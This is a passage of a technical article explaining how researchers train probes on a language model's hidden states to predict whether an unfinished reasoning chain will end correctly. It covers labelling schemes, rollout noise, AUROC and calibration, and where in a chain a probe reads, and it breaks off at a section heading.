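# Reading the correctness of an unfinished reasoning chain from a language model's hidden states

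## Hidden states, probes and unfinished reasoning chains

A language model that works through a problem in writing produces a reasoning chain, the step-by-step text before its final answer. As it writes, it also computes hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers that never appear in the text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the hidden states of an unfinished chain whether its final answer will be right. For example, *You Only Think Once* (2026) uses a probe on models that handle both images and text. The probe checks a running chain at regular intervals and predicts whether continuing it will yield a finished, correct answer. A system with a reliable probe could abandon a failing chain early and save computation.

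*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what the layers of a neural network do, and language researchers then used probes to look for grammar. In 2022 and 2023, researchers began to look for truth as well. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) searched for a truth direction without labels, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on short, finished statements about topics such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Each statement was already true or false when it was probed. From 2025, researchers could study reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose chains often contain several attempts at an answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed those attempts, and *Temporal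 Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) moved the probe from the end of the question into the mathematical chain.

### How a model writes a chain

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which generate one token at a time. At each step, the model takes in the question and everything it has generated so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text.

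Each round passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the process as a running sum. Every token position has its own vector, which starts as a fixed list of numbers for that token. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at that position alone:

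h(layer) = h(layer below) + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state is the value of this vector at one token and one layer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 32 layers and 2,560 entries in each hidden state. A thousand-token chain in this model produces 32,000 hidden states, of which a probe typically reads one or a handful.

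Attention in a text-generating model covers only the text so far, so the hidden state at token 300 of a chain depends only on the question and the chain up to that token. It can carry information about any part of that text, although in practice it will not keep all of it. Its information about later tokens is limited to what the text so far makes likely. Because the model chooses tokens partly at random, two chains with the same question and first 300 tokens have the same hidden states up to that point but may end in different answers, so a probe on those states can only predict how a chain will end.

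Sometimes a probe can predict the answer only shortly before the model writes it. Han and colleagues gave the model puzzles with several candidate answers and tried to read the final answer from hidden states at various distances before its first appearance in the model's conclusion. Their probe was right 18% of the time at sixteen tokens before the answer, which is about chance, and 86% of the time at one token before. A hidden state has to contain whatever the model needs to write the next token, so what a probe's success means depends a good deal on where the probe reads.

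### The linear probe and its training

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a probability with one formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends on how far a state lies along it. This is why researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "correctness direction".

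The main attraction of a linear probe is its simplicity. A more powerful classifier might compute the property itself or memorise its training examples, in which case its success would reveal little about the hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who retrained probes on random labels, which a probe can only learn by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while the gap tended to be small for non-linear probes. Zhang and colleagues allowed their probe an extra, non-linear layer, but many of their searches for the best settings still ended with a linear probe.

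To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers and saves the chains. Each chain is labelled 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and in the simplest scheme every prefix of the chain inherits that label. The researcher then stores the hidden states at the chosen tokens, usually from several layers, and adjusts w and b to make p high for states labelled 1 and low for states labelled 0. The model's weights stay fixed. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is −log p for a state labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a state labelled 0, so confident mistakes produce large errors. Among other methods, Marks and Tegmark used one that needs no such optimisation, which averages the states in each class and takes the difference between the two averages as w.

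Overfitting is a serious risk because a probe with 2,560 weights, trained on perhaps a thousand questions, can separate its training examples perfectly by chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the ordinary precautions of putting the entries of h on a common scale, penalising large weights, and dividing the data by question. The division is easy to get wrong because hidden states from one chain are very similar. If a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, the probe is tested on near-copies of its training examples. Dividing by question keeps all the states from a chain in the same set.

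The researcher must also choose which layer to probe. The sound procedure is to fit one probe per layer, pick the best on a separate validation set, and only then run that probe on the test questions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, had only a training and a test set for each task, and reported the test score of the best layer. This can hardly matter when the score is 0.99, but one of their models scored 0.69 on logical deduction, and a little of that margin over guessing may come from choosing the layer by its test score.

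### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands, and training on other questions had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Six new chains arrive, each cut off halfway:

| Chain | Hidden state h | Final answer | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | right | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| B | (2, 2) | right | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| C | (1, 2) | right | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |
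| D | (1, 1) | wrong | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.50 |
| E | (0, 1) | wrong | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 |
| F | (0, 2) | wrong | 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | 0.05 |

The standard summary of such a table is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random right chain above a random wrong one. Three right and three wrong chains make nine pairs. A and B each outrank D, E and F, which gives six pairs in the correct order. C outranks E and F but not D, which adds two more, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

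The same six points show why the test questions must be new. With w = (2, 1), the products w·h would be 5, 6 and 4 for A, B and C, and 3, 1 and 2 for D, E and F, which is a perfect ranking. A researcher who fitted and tested the probe on these six chains could report an AUROC of 1 without learning whether the probe works on a seventh.

Researchers prefer AUROC to plain accuracy because right and wrong cases are rarely equal in number. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on grade-school arithmetic got 84% of its intermediate answers right. A probe that ignored the hidden state and always predicted success would have had 84% accuracy on that model, but an AUROC of 0.5.

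AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing b in the example from −1 to 2 keeps the order the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but the average of the six probabilities rises from 0.42 to 0.84 when only half of the chains succeed. The probe is now badly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 prefixes that a calibrated probe scores at about 0.8, about 80 go on to a right answer. If only 60 do, the probe is overconfident by 0.2 in that range. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ranges and averages the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more cases. If another 300 prefixes scored 0.3 and exactly 90 of them succeeded, the error over all 400 would be (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0)/400 = 0.05. This average is small despite the large gap at 0.8, where a system might decide to trust the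 answer.

In real data too, a probe can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe on logic puzzles and another on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested both on new AIME problems. The puzzle probe ranked the answers as well as the AIME probe (0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error was 0.31 against 0.10. Someone could use either probe to compare prefixes, but could not rely on the puzzle probe to decide when to stop at "90% sure".

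### Decoding, representing and using

If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on new questions, this supports the fairly modest claim that information about eventual correctness can be decoded from the hidden states using labeled training data. Something can carry information without representing anything, as smoke carries information about fire in the stock example that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats. Similarly, if long questions tend to be hard, a hidden state that varies with question length will carry some information about correctness, even if the model contains nothing like an assessment of its own progress.

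A further claim is that the model represents eventual correctness, meaning that some pattern in its hidden states stands for "this is going to come out right". Philosophers disagree about what would settle this. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, a good probe is already strong evidence. Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, also requires that the system use the information to perform its task and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting. The paper drops the second of these requirements because it holds that misrepresentation adds nothing to a test for whether a system represents at all. The requirement is still relevant in practice for correctness probes, because the AUROC does not distinguish between two kinds of error. When a probe gives 0.9 to a chain that then fails, the model's own state may have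 wrongly represented the chain as on track, or the model may have had no such state and the probe made the error.

A further claim is that the model uses the information, so that its later text would change if the information were different. A probe's score cannot establish this, because researchers train the probe separately and the model does not use its output. Belinkov describes an experiment he co-authored in which researchers trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' internal states. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are best at generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with an intervention, changing the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

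Being able to decode correctness from the hidden states is enough for cutting off bad chains, provided the decoding also works on new data, but it is not enough to support a claim about how the model reasons. The distinction between representing information and using it is also less sharp than the terms suggest, since Harding's definition of representation includes use.

### Which answer, and whether it is right

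A probe that predicts which answer the model will give is easy to mistake for one that predicts whether the answer is right. Cox and colleagues built the former. They took yes-or-no tasks, read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and predicted the model's eventual "yes" or "no". For Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model from Google, on questions about anachronisms, the AUROC was 0.999. The same model answered only 88% of those questions correctly. The probe was therefore forecasting wrong answers about as well as right ones. (On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, the forecasts were clearly weaker, which suggests that there the answer takes shape during the chain.)

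A probe can predict a model's answer perfectly and still predict its correctness no better than chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half with the true answer "yes" and half with "no", and gets 40 of each half right. A perfect answer probe scores 1 before every "yes" the model gives and 0 before every "no". Half of the 80 right answers then score 1, and so do half of the 20 wrong ones, so the probe's AUROC for correctness is exactly 0.5.

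The formula p = sigmoid(w·h + b) can be used to predict different targets, so the label has to be checked in each case. In their main analysis, Han and colleagues kept only chains that ended correctly, so each chain's final answer is also the right answer. Because the data contain no failures, the result doesn't show whether a probe can tell success from failure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses the formula to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain into a run without reasoning makes the model produce the right answer.

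The labels for an answer probe come directly from the model's own output. Labelling data for a correctness probe also requires an answer key and a rule for applying it to a chain that has not yet reached an answer.

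## Deciding what "correct" means before there is an answer

An unfinished chain has no final answer to compare with the key, and researchers have used at least five labels instead:

- the final outcome of the chain, copied back to every earlier point
- the correctness of the next answer that the chain writes down
- the validity of the latest step, taken on its own
- reachability, or whether a right answer is still possible from this point
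- the continuation value, or the probability that the model reaches a right answer if it carries on from this point, which researchers estimate with rollouts (continuations sampled from the same prefix)

These labels can disagree about the same prefix, so two probes that both predict "correctness" may have learned quite different things.

### One chain under five labels

In an invented example, a model works through an algebra problem in five steps and reaches a wrong answer. Prefix 0 is the question alone, prefix 1 adds the first step, and so on. The model continues from each prefix eight times, and a grader counts how many of the final answers are right.

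| Prefix | What the latest step does | Right rollouts (of 8) | Success rate | Best rate from here on | Copied outcome | Next answer | Latest step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (question only) | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | wrong | right | – |
| 1 | sets up the equation | 5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | wrong | right | yes |
| 2 | makes an arithmetic slip | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | repairs the slip, writes a right answer | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | wrong | right | yes |
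| 4 | doubts the answer, drops a minus sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong | no |
| 5 | calculates on from the wrong sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong | unclear |

The success rate at each prefix is an estimate of the continuation value. A prefix's best rate from here on is the highest success rate at that prefix or any later one. If a chain counts as lost once this best rate is 0.1 or lower, the example is lost at prefix 4, where the minus sign disappears.

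The copied label is "wrong" in all six rows, although the model was more likely than not to succeed from each of the first three prefixes. At prefix 2 the latest step is invalid, yet the success rate is as high as it was for the bare question because this model usually corrects the error. Stopping at prefix 3 and taking the answer already written would give the correct answer, but letting the model continue would do so only half the time. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) treats the chance of success if reasoning continues and the correctness of an answer forced now as separate questions.

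### Copying the outcome back

The copied label takes the least work to produce, because one chain and one grade are enough to label every prefix, but it also discards the most information. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) points out that a chain can reach a right final answer either by being valid throughout or by going wrong and recovering.

Even so, training on copied labels rewards a probe for estimating how often chains with a given hidden state end correctly, rather than for scoring every point of a failed chain as bad. Suppose 100 prefixes in the training data produce the same hidden state, and 70 of the chains end correctly. The probe has to give all 100 the same score p. Its total cross-entropy on them is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7, the fraction that ended correctly.

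Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved a version of this for squared error and for models that score the partial text directly. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove it for probes on hidden states. Write Y = 1 if the chain ends correctly and Y = 0 if it does not. The best possible probe is then

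g(h) = E[Y | h]

which is the expected outcome given the hidden states h that the probe reads. It equals the continuation value if those hidden states keep everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome. If two equally common prefixes have continuation values of 0.9 and 0.3 but look identical at the token and layers the probe reads, the best probe gives both 0.6. Subhnil and colleagues did not test whether the condition holds in their models, and they note that a reading at one token and two layers may well lose something.

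The result also describes the best function of any form, fitted to unlimited data, and a linear probe may be unable to represent that function. The training set contains less independent information than its size suggests, because a chain with 40 steps supplies 40 examples that all carry the same label from a single outcome. Long chains also count for more than short ones unless the researcher reweights the examples.

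Copied labels also limit the test score a probe can reach. Suppose half of all prefixes have a continuation value of 0.75 and half 0.25. A probe that knew these values exactly would reach an AUROC of only 0.75 against the copied labels, because a quarter of the high-value prefixes end in wrong answers and a quarter of the low-value ones end in correct answers. A modest AUROC early in a chain can mean that the probe is poor or that the outcome is still undecided.

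### The next answer

Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by labelling the next intermediate answer. They split each chain at paragraphs containing a marker such as "wait" or "alternatively", then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extract any answer from each piece and check it against the true one. They merged pieces without an answer into the nearest piece that had one. In most of their experiments, the probe read the last token of a piece, where the answer was already written. In one experiment, they also gave the label to all earlier paragraphs in the piece, again copying a label backwards but over a shorter distance.

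This label suits a system that must decide whether to stop and accept the current answer. It is less suited to deciding whether to abandon a chain, since a right answer may follow a wrong intermediate one. It also requires chains that state complete answers along the way, and a long proof or plan may not contain one until the end.

### Whether the step is valid

Judging each step on its own doesn't require predicting how the chain will end. It is the natural approach for finding where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers interested in it have mostly been those who build process reward models, separate language models trained to score the steps of a solution.

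Judging the steps is the difficult part. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and had experts with doctoral-level training mark the first faulty step in each. A step counted as faulty if it contained a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition that mattered, and the experts could also use their own judgement. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. For about 30% of the solutions, no three of the five agreed, and Zheng and colleagues discarded these. The remaining solutions are presumably the clearer cases, so a probe's score on them may overstate its accuracy.

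They asked only for the first error because validity becomes hard to define after it. If a step finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the next step may follow correctly from x = 2. Some people would call that next step valid and others would not, which is why prefix 5 in the example has no clear label. When a reasoning model often corrects its earlier work, labelling only up to the first error leaves much of the chain unlabelled.

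### Whether a solution is still reachable

In a small enough game, a computer can check reachability by search. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues did this for an arithmetic puzzle in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) and found that the directions for reachability and for the copied final outcome only partly agreed.

Ordinary text has no such exact test. In one sense a right answer is always reachable, since the model could write "this is all wrong" and start again. The arithmetic puzzle avoids this problem by counting only forward moves, not returns to an earlier position. For ordinary text, researchers usually ask whether this particular model ever recovers in practice, so they again need rollouts and a threshold.

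### The continuation value

The usual estimate of a prefix's continuation value is the fraction of K rollouts from that prefix that end correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this soft estimation and contrasts it with hard estimation, which gives the prefix a 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and a 0 otherwise. In the example, the soft labels fall from 0.75 to 0, while the hard labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

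The value depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it, since a stronger model would reach a correct answer from more prefixes. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) normally continues each prefix with the model that wrote it, but also allows a fixed second model to do so, which puts prefixes from different models on a common scale. If a probe is meant to forecast how a model's own chain will end, the continuations should come from that model, with the same sampling settings.

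Rollouts take a lot of compute. The six prefixes in the example need 48 rollouts, which could total almost 200,000 tokens for a single chain at the limit of 4,096 tokens per rollout that Subhnil and colleagues set.

They are still cheaper than experts, and many researchers have used them as a substitute for step validity. The main problem, described in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), is that the continuing model may repair a faulty step and reach the right answer anyway. The paper proposes dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question, with a cut-off chosen to match human labels. Under this ratio, the arithmetic slip in the example would still score 0.75/0.75 = 1. *SCAN* (2025) notes the opposite error, in which a weak continuing model fails after a good step.

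Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much the substitution reduces performance. They trained scoring models on three kinds of step label and tested them on *ProcessBench*. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error and accuracy on solutions that don't.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (average F1) | Picking the best of eight solutions (average accuracy) |
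|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human experts | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels did best at finding errors, even with less than a third of the data. The order reversed for picking a solution with a right final answer, although the differences were small and a plain majority vote (66.2%) beat all three. Keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the judging model placed the error at the same step left about 40% of the data. Rollouts do badly at finding errors already made, but they estimate whether a solution will reach a right answer. A forecasting probe predicts the same thing, so these results don't show that rollouts are a bad label for it.

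### Three ways to fail

Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong chains into three types using the highest rollout success rate from the current step onward, with a threshold of 0.1. They ran two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems and cut the chains into steps of at least 400 tokens. They sampled rollouts from the question alone, from the first two steps and from every second step after that.

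- In a capability gap, the best rate is at or below 0.1 from the bare question onwards.
- In a near miss, the best rate stays above 0.1 to the end, so the model could still have succeeded from the last prefix tested.
- In a chain that becomes unrecoverable partway (a "PIT" in their paper), the best rate starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below at a later step. The example is of this type.

Near misses, chains lost partway, and capability gaps all get the same copied label, but they call for different responses. Another attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding after a near miss or a chain lost partway, but little chance in a capability gap. Only a chain lost partway has a particular step at which it could no longer recover.

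Their counts imply that about 56% of the smaller model's wrong chains were capability gaps, 39% became unrecoverable partway and 5% were near misses. For the larger model, the shares were roughly 53%, 38% and 9%. These shares barely changed when the threshold moved between 0.05 and 0.1.

The definition uses the best later success rate because a rate of zero may be temporary, as when a chain follows a bad idea and then drops it. The drawback is that the label at a prefix depends on what the chain happened to do afterwards, which a probe given only that prefix may be unable to predict.

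"Capability gap" is also a strong name for a finding that hardly any sampled continuation succeeded within the experiment's limits. The original chains had a budget of about 16,000 tokens and the rollouts only 4,096, so a model that needed 6,000 more tokens to solve a problem from a given prefix would presumably have failed.

### How noisy rollout labels are

If the true success rate at a prefix is 0.1, eight independent rollouts will all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A hard label would therefore be 0 in 43% of cases and 1 in the rest, and two researchers who labelled the same prefix separately would disagree about half the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of the noise, in which positive labels based on only one or two successes are the least reliable.

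Eight failures in eight rollouts do not establish that a prefix is hopeless either, because a true success rate of 0.31 would still produce them about one time in twenty. At a true rate of 0.7, the standard error with eight rollouts is 0.16, so the small dip from 6 successes to 5 and back in the example is no evidence that the first step did any harm.

Taking the best of many noisy rates creates an error in the other direction. Suppose a chain is nearly lost, with a true success rate of 0.05 at each of its ten remaining prefixes. With eight rollouts per prefix, one success gives a measured rate of 0.125, above the threshold, and the chance of at least one success among the 80 rollouts is 98%. The chain would then seem lost later than it was, or seem to be a near miss. Subhnil and colleagues retested some prefixes with 16 rollouts, so that a prefix with a single success has a rate of 0.0625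 and no longer counts as recoverable.

Each set of their rollouts also mixed one greedy rollout, in which the model always took its most probable token, with random samples. The average success rate therefore depends on the number of rollouts, because the greedy one has less weight in a larger set. With eight rollouts and a sampled success rate of 0.1, the expected average is 0.21 if the greedy rollout succeeds and 0.09 if it fails. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) has a cleaner design, with 16 rollouts per prefix and the same sampling settings as the original chain.

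Subhnil and colleagues labelled the same chains twice, with different numbers of rollouts, and their results show the combined effect. Using the smaller set of rollouts, they labelled 815 chains as lost partway. Using the larger set, they assigned 84 of those chains to another type, mostly capability gaps. We shouldn't expect a probe to agree with labels like these much more often than the two sets of labels agree with each other.

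### Wrong grades and wrong reasons

More rollouts reduce random noise but do not fix grading errors. The grader in the same study rejected some right answers because they said "true" where the key said "yes", or because the key gave only a letter. It also marked unreadable answers as wrong, which affected around a tenth of the wrong chains. If such a mistake repeats in every rollout on a problem, a solvable problem can look like a capability gap. Consistent with this, capability gaps made up 43% of one set of 6,372 problems for the larger model, but 65% of the problems in that set with a grading defect. Still, correcting the known errors changed the overall shares of the three types by less than one percentage point. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* gives unreadable answers their own category, so they are not counted as real mistakes.

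A solution can also reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with right final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school arithmetic and 51.8% of those for the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual study of 455 olympiad problems in which only 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 came with fully correct reasoning. These figures come from older models, and the same paper reports that the gap between right answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models.

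The copied outcome, the next answer and the continuation value all count these solutions as successes. This matters if the probe is meant to check the reasoning, though not if it is only meant to predict the answer. It can also affect training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared grading whole solutions by their final answers with grading them using a large model trained to score steps. The large model's grades produced noticeably better scoring models, which the paper attributes to how the large model handled right answers with bad reasoning.

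A language model used as the judge also makes errors. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, report that their judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with human step labels 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. But high overall agreement can hide errors in the cases that matter most. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) had leading models grade solutions with known flaws. When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, the models gave full marks at most 2.6% of the time. When the answer was right but the reasoning was invalid, the rate ranged from 16.6% (Claude Fable 5) to 74.8% (o1). Step labels from such a judge are biased by whether the final answer is correct, so a probe trained on them may learn to predict that instead of whether the steps are valid.

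## Choosing what a probe reads: tokens, sentences or steps

A researcher who has settled on a label still has to decide where in the chain the probe will read. Papers usually sum up this decision in one phrase, such as "token-level" or "sentence-level", but it involves four separate choices:

- the unit that receives one label, which can be a token, a sentence, a step or a whole chain
- the token positions where the probe reads hidden states
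- the pooling rule that turns several hidden states or scores into one
- the unit on which the researcher scores the results

Two papers can both work at the level of sentences but differ in what they look for and which tokens their probes read. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for sentences that introduce wrong or unsupported content. Their probe reads every token in a sentence and gives somewhat more weight to the later ones. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. Their probe reads only the last token of each sentence and combines the readings from several recent sentences. One of their measures is the share of chains in which the probe fires within two sentences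 of the point where the model settles. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' study of intermediate answers for comparison.

| | Lu and colleagues | Scalena and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unit | sentence | sentence | piece of the chain containing an answer |
| Positions read | every token in the sentence | last token of each sentence | last token of the piece |
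| Pooling | fixed weights within the sentence | learned weights across recent sentences | none |
| Results scored on | sentences | whole chains | pieces |

The model computes hidden states only for tokens, so any vector for a longer unit is something the researcher has built from them.

### Why a token-level probe can fail

The simplest token-level design labels every token with the chain's outcome and trains the probe on all of them. This produces a lot of training data, but there are several reasons to expect a weak probe.

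Most tokens carry little information about whether a chain will succeed. In "so the remaining area is 12", the words "so" and "the" could come from a good chain or a bad one. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, start from the observation that a few words often decide whether an answer to a factual question is true, and that the position of those words varies. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied single hidden states from arithmetic chains into runs where the model answered directly. States from some tokens helped the model reach the right answer far more often than others, and those from verbs and names of things helped more than those from mathematical tokens. The experiment tested what a hidden state can do in another run, so it doesn't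 directly show where a correctness probe should read, but it suggests that useful information is unevenly spread.

Hidden states also vary strongly with the current word and the next one. The state at "the" differs from the state at "7" in many ways that have nothing to do with correctness. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that, late in the context, the task and the current token together accounted for most of the variance in hidden states. Those experiments studied how a model infers its task, and the share could be different in a long reasoning chain. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) found that the last token's state in Qwen2.5-14B was much better than an average over tokens for predicting the next token (91% accuracy against 54%), but much worse for classifying banking texts (34% against 85%). A token-level probe has to find a direction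 along which all this variation roughly cancels out.

The outcome label copied to each token is also mostly noise for that token. Because 300 tokens from one chain share the same outcome, they supply only one draw of that noise.

The hidden states of neighbouring tokens are not independent either, because the tokens share almost all of their context. Niu and colleagues observe that neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores. Human labels can add to this dependence. *CORTEX* (2026), which detects unsupported tokens in answers based on retrieved documents, notes that annotators mark whole spans, so adjacent tokens usually get the same label.

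Suppose a researcher trains a probe with 2,560 weights on every token of 1,000 chains, each 300 tokens long and answering a different question. The data has 300,000 rows, about 117 per weight, but only 1,000 independent outcomes, fewer than one per weight. The effective sample size is closer to the number of questions than the number of tokens. Adding questions helps more than sampling more chains per question, because chains for the same question share its difficulty. A confidence interval that treats all 300,000 rows as independent could be too narrow by a factor of up to √300, or about 17.

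These problems come largely from the copied label and do not rule out reading individual tokens. Contrary to the sentence-level papers, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that cutting text into steps limits a detector's precision, and they successfully trained detectors on labels made for individual tokens. *try training token level probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment with both kinds of label. A probe trained on one label copied to every token did badly. The post's explanation is that early tokens contain no information about whether the statement will be false. A probe trained on about a hundred statements with the false words marked individually worked much better.

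Eventual correctness is hard to label by marking individual words, because an unfinished chain may contain no single word that makes it fail. A researcher could instead estimate the continuation value at every token, but with eight rollouts per token, a 300-token chain would need 2,400 rollouts.

### What the end of a sentence offers

At the end of a sentence, the model has finished making a claim. The words "the remaining area is" can't be right or wrong until the model completes them, as in "the remaining area is 12." A later word in the sentence, such as "cm" or "not", may also change what an earlier number meant.

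Attention covers only earlier text, so the first word's hidden state contains nothing about how the sentence turned out, while the last token's can draw on the whole sentence. But nothing generally requires the model to store a full summary there.

Some evidence suggests that models gather information at punctuation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that commas and full stops in sentiment tasks sometimes mattered as much as the emotional phrases before them. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that setting hidden states at full stops to zero in an early layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reduced the model's performance. Neither paper tested whether hidden states at full stops contain information about the success of a long reasoning chain.

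The last token of a sentence is also comparable across sentences. It is usually a full stop, so the part of the hidden state that depends on the current token hardly changes between examples. What comes next varies more. A reasoning model may carry on, state an answer or start checking its work, and the part of the hidden state that prepares this choice could help a probe.

Reading the hidden state at the end of a sentence is a convenient convention. The most informative token may be the number just before the full stop or a verb in the middle, and the hidden state at the full stop may have lost some of that information.

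### When averaging helps

A simple model shows how much a probe can gain from averaging. Suppose its score at each token follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and tokens in right chains score 0.3 higher on average than tokens in wrong ones. When two classes differ by d standard deviations,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The √2 comes from comparing two scores that are both noisy. For d = 0.3, the AUROC of a single token is about 0.58.

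Averaging n tokens keeps the difference at 0.3 but reduces the noise. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation ρ, the difference becomes

d × √(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

standard deviations of the average. The fraction under the root is the number of independent tokens that would be equally useful. For a sentence of 25 tokens:

| Correlation of the noise | Equivalent independent tokens | Difference in standard deviations | AUROC of the average |
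|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 halves the gain over a single token. Adding more tokens doesn't solve the problem, because at correlation ρ the average can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent tokens. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand tokens is no better than averaging two independent ones, and the AUROC stays at about 0.62.

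The result reverses if the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose 2 of the 25 tokens in a correct chain score 2 standard deviations higher than all other tokens, and the noise is independent. The sentence average then differs by 2 × 2/25 = 0.16 between correct and incorrect chains. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, so d is 0.8 and the AUROC is about 0.71. Reading only one of the two informative tokens gives an AUROC of 0.92, but reading any one of the other 23 gives 0.5.

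In the same example, suppose the researcher scores every token separately instead of scoring sentences. Only 8% of the tokens in right chains are informative, so the AUROC is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.92 × 0.5, or about 0.53. The reported result ranges from 0.5 to 0.92 depending on which tokens the researcher reads and scores, even though the hidden states and the probe's direction stay the same.

A researcher can check which situation applies from stored scores on validation chains. They have to measure the correlation separately within right and wrong chains, because a real difference between the two groups would otherwise look like correlated noise.

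### Cutting a chain into sentences and steps

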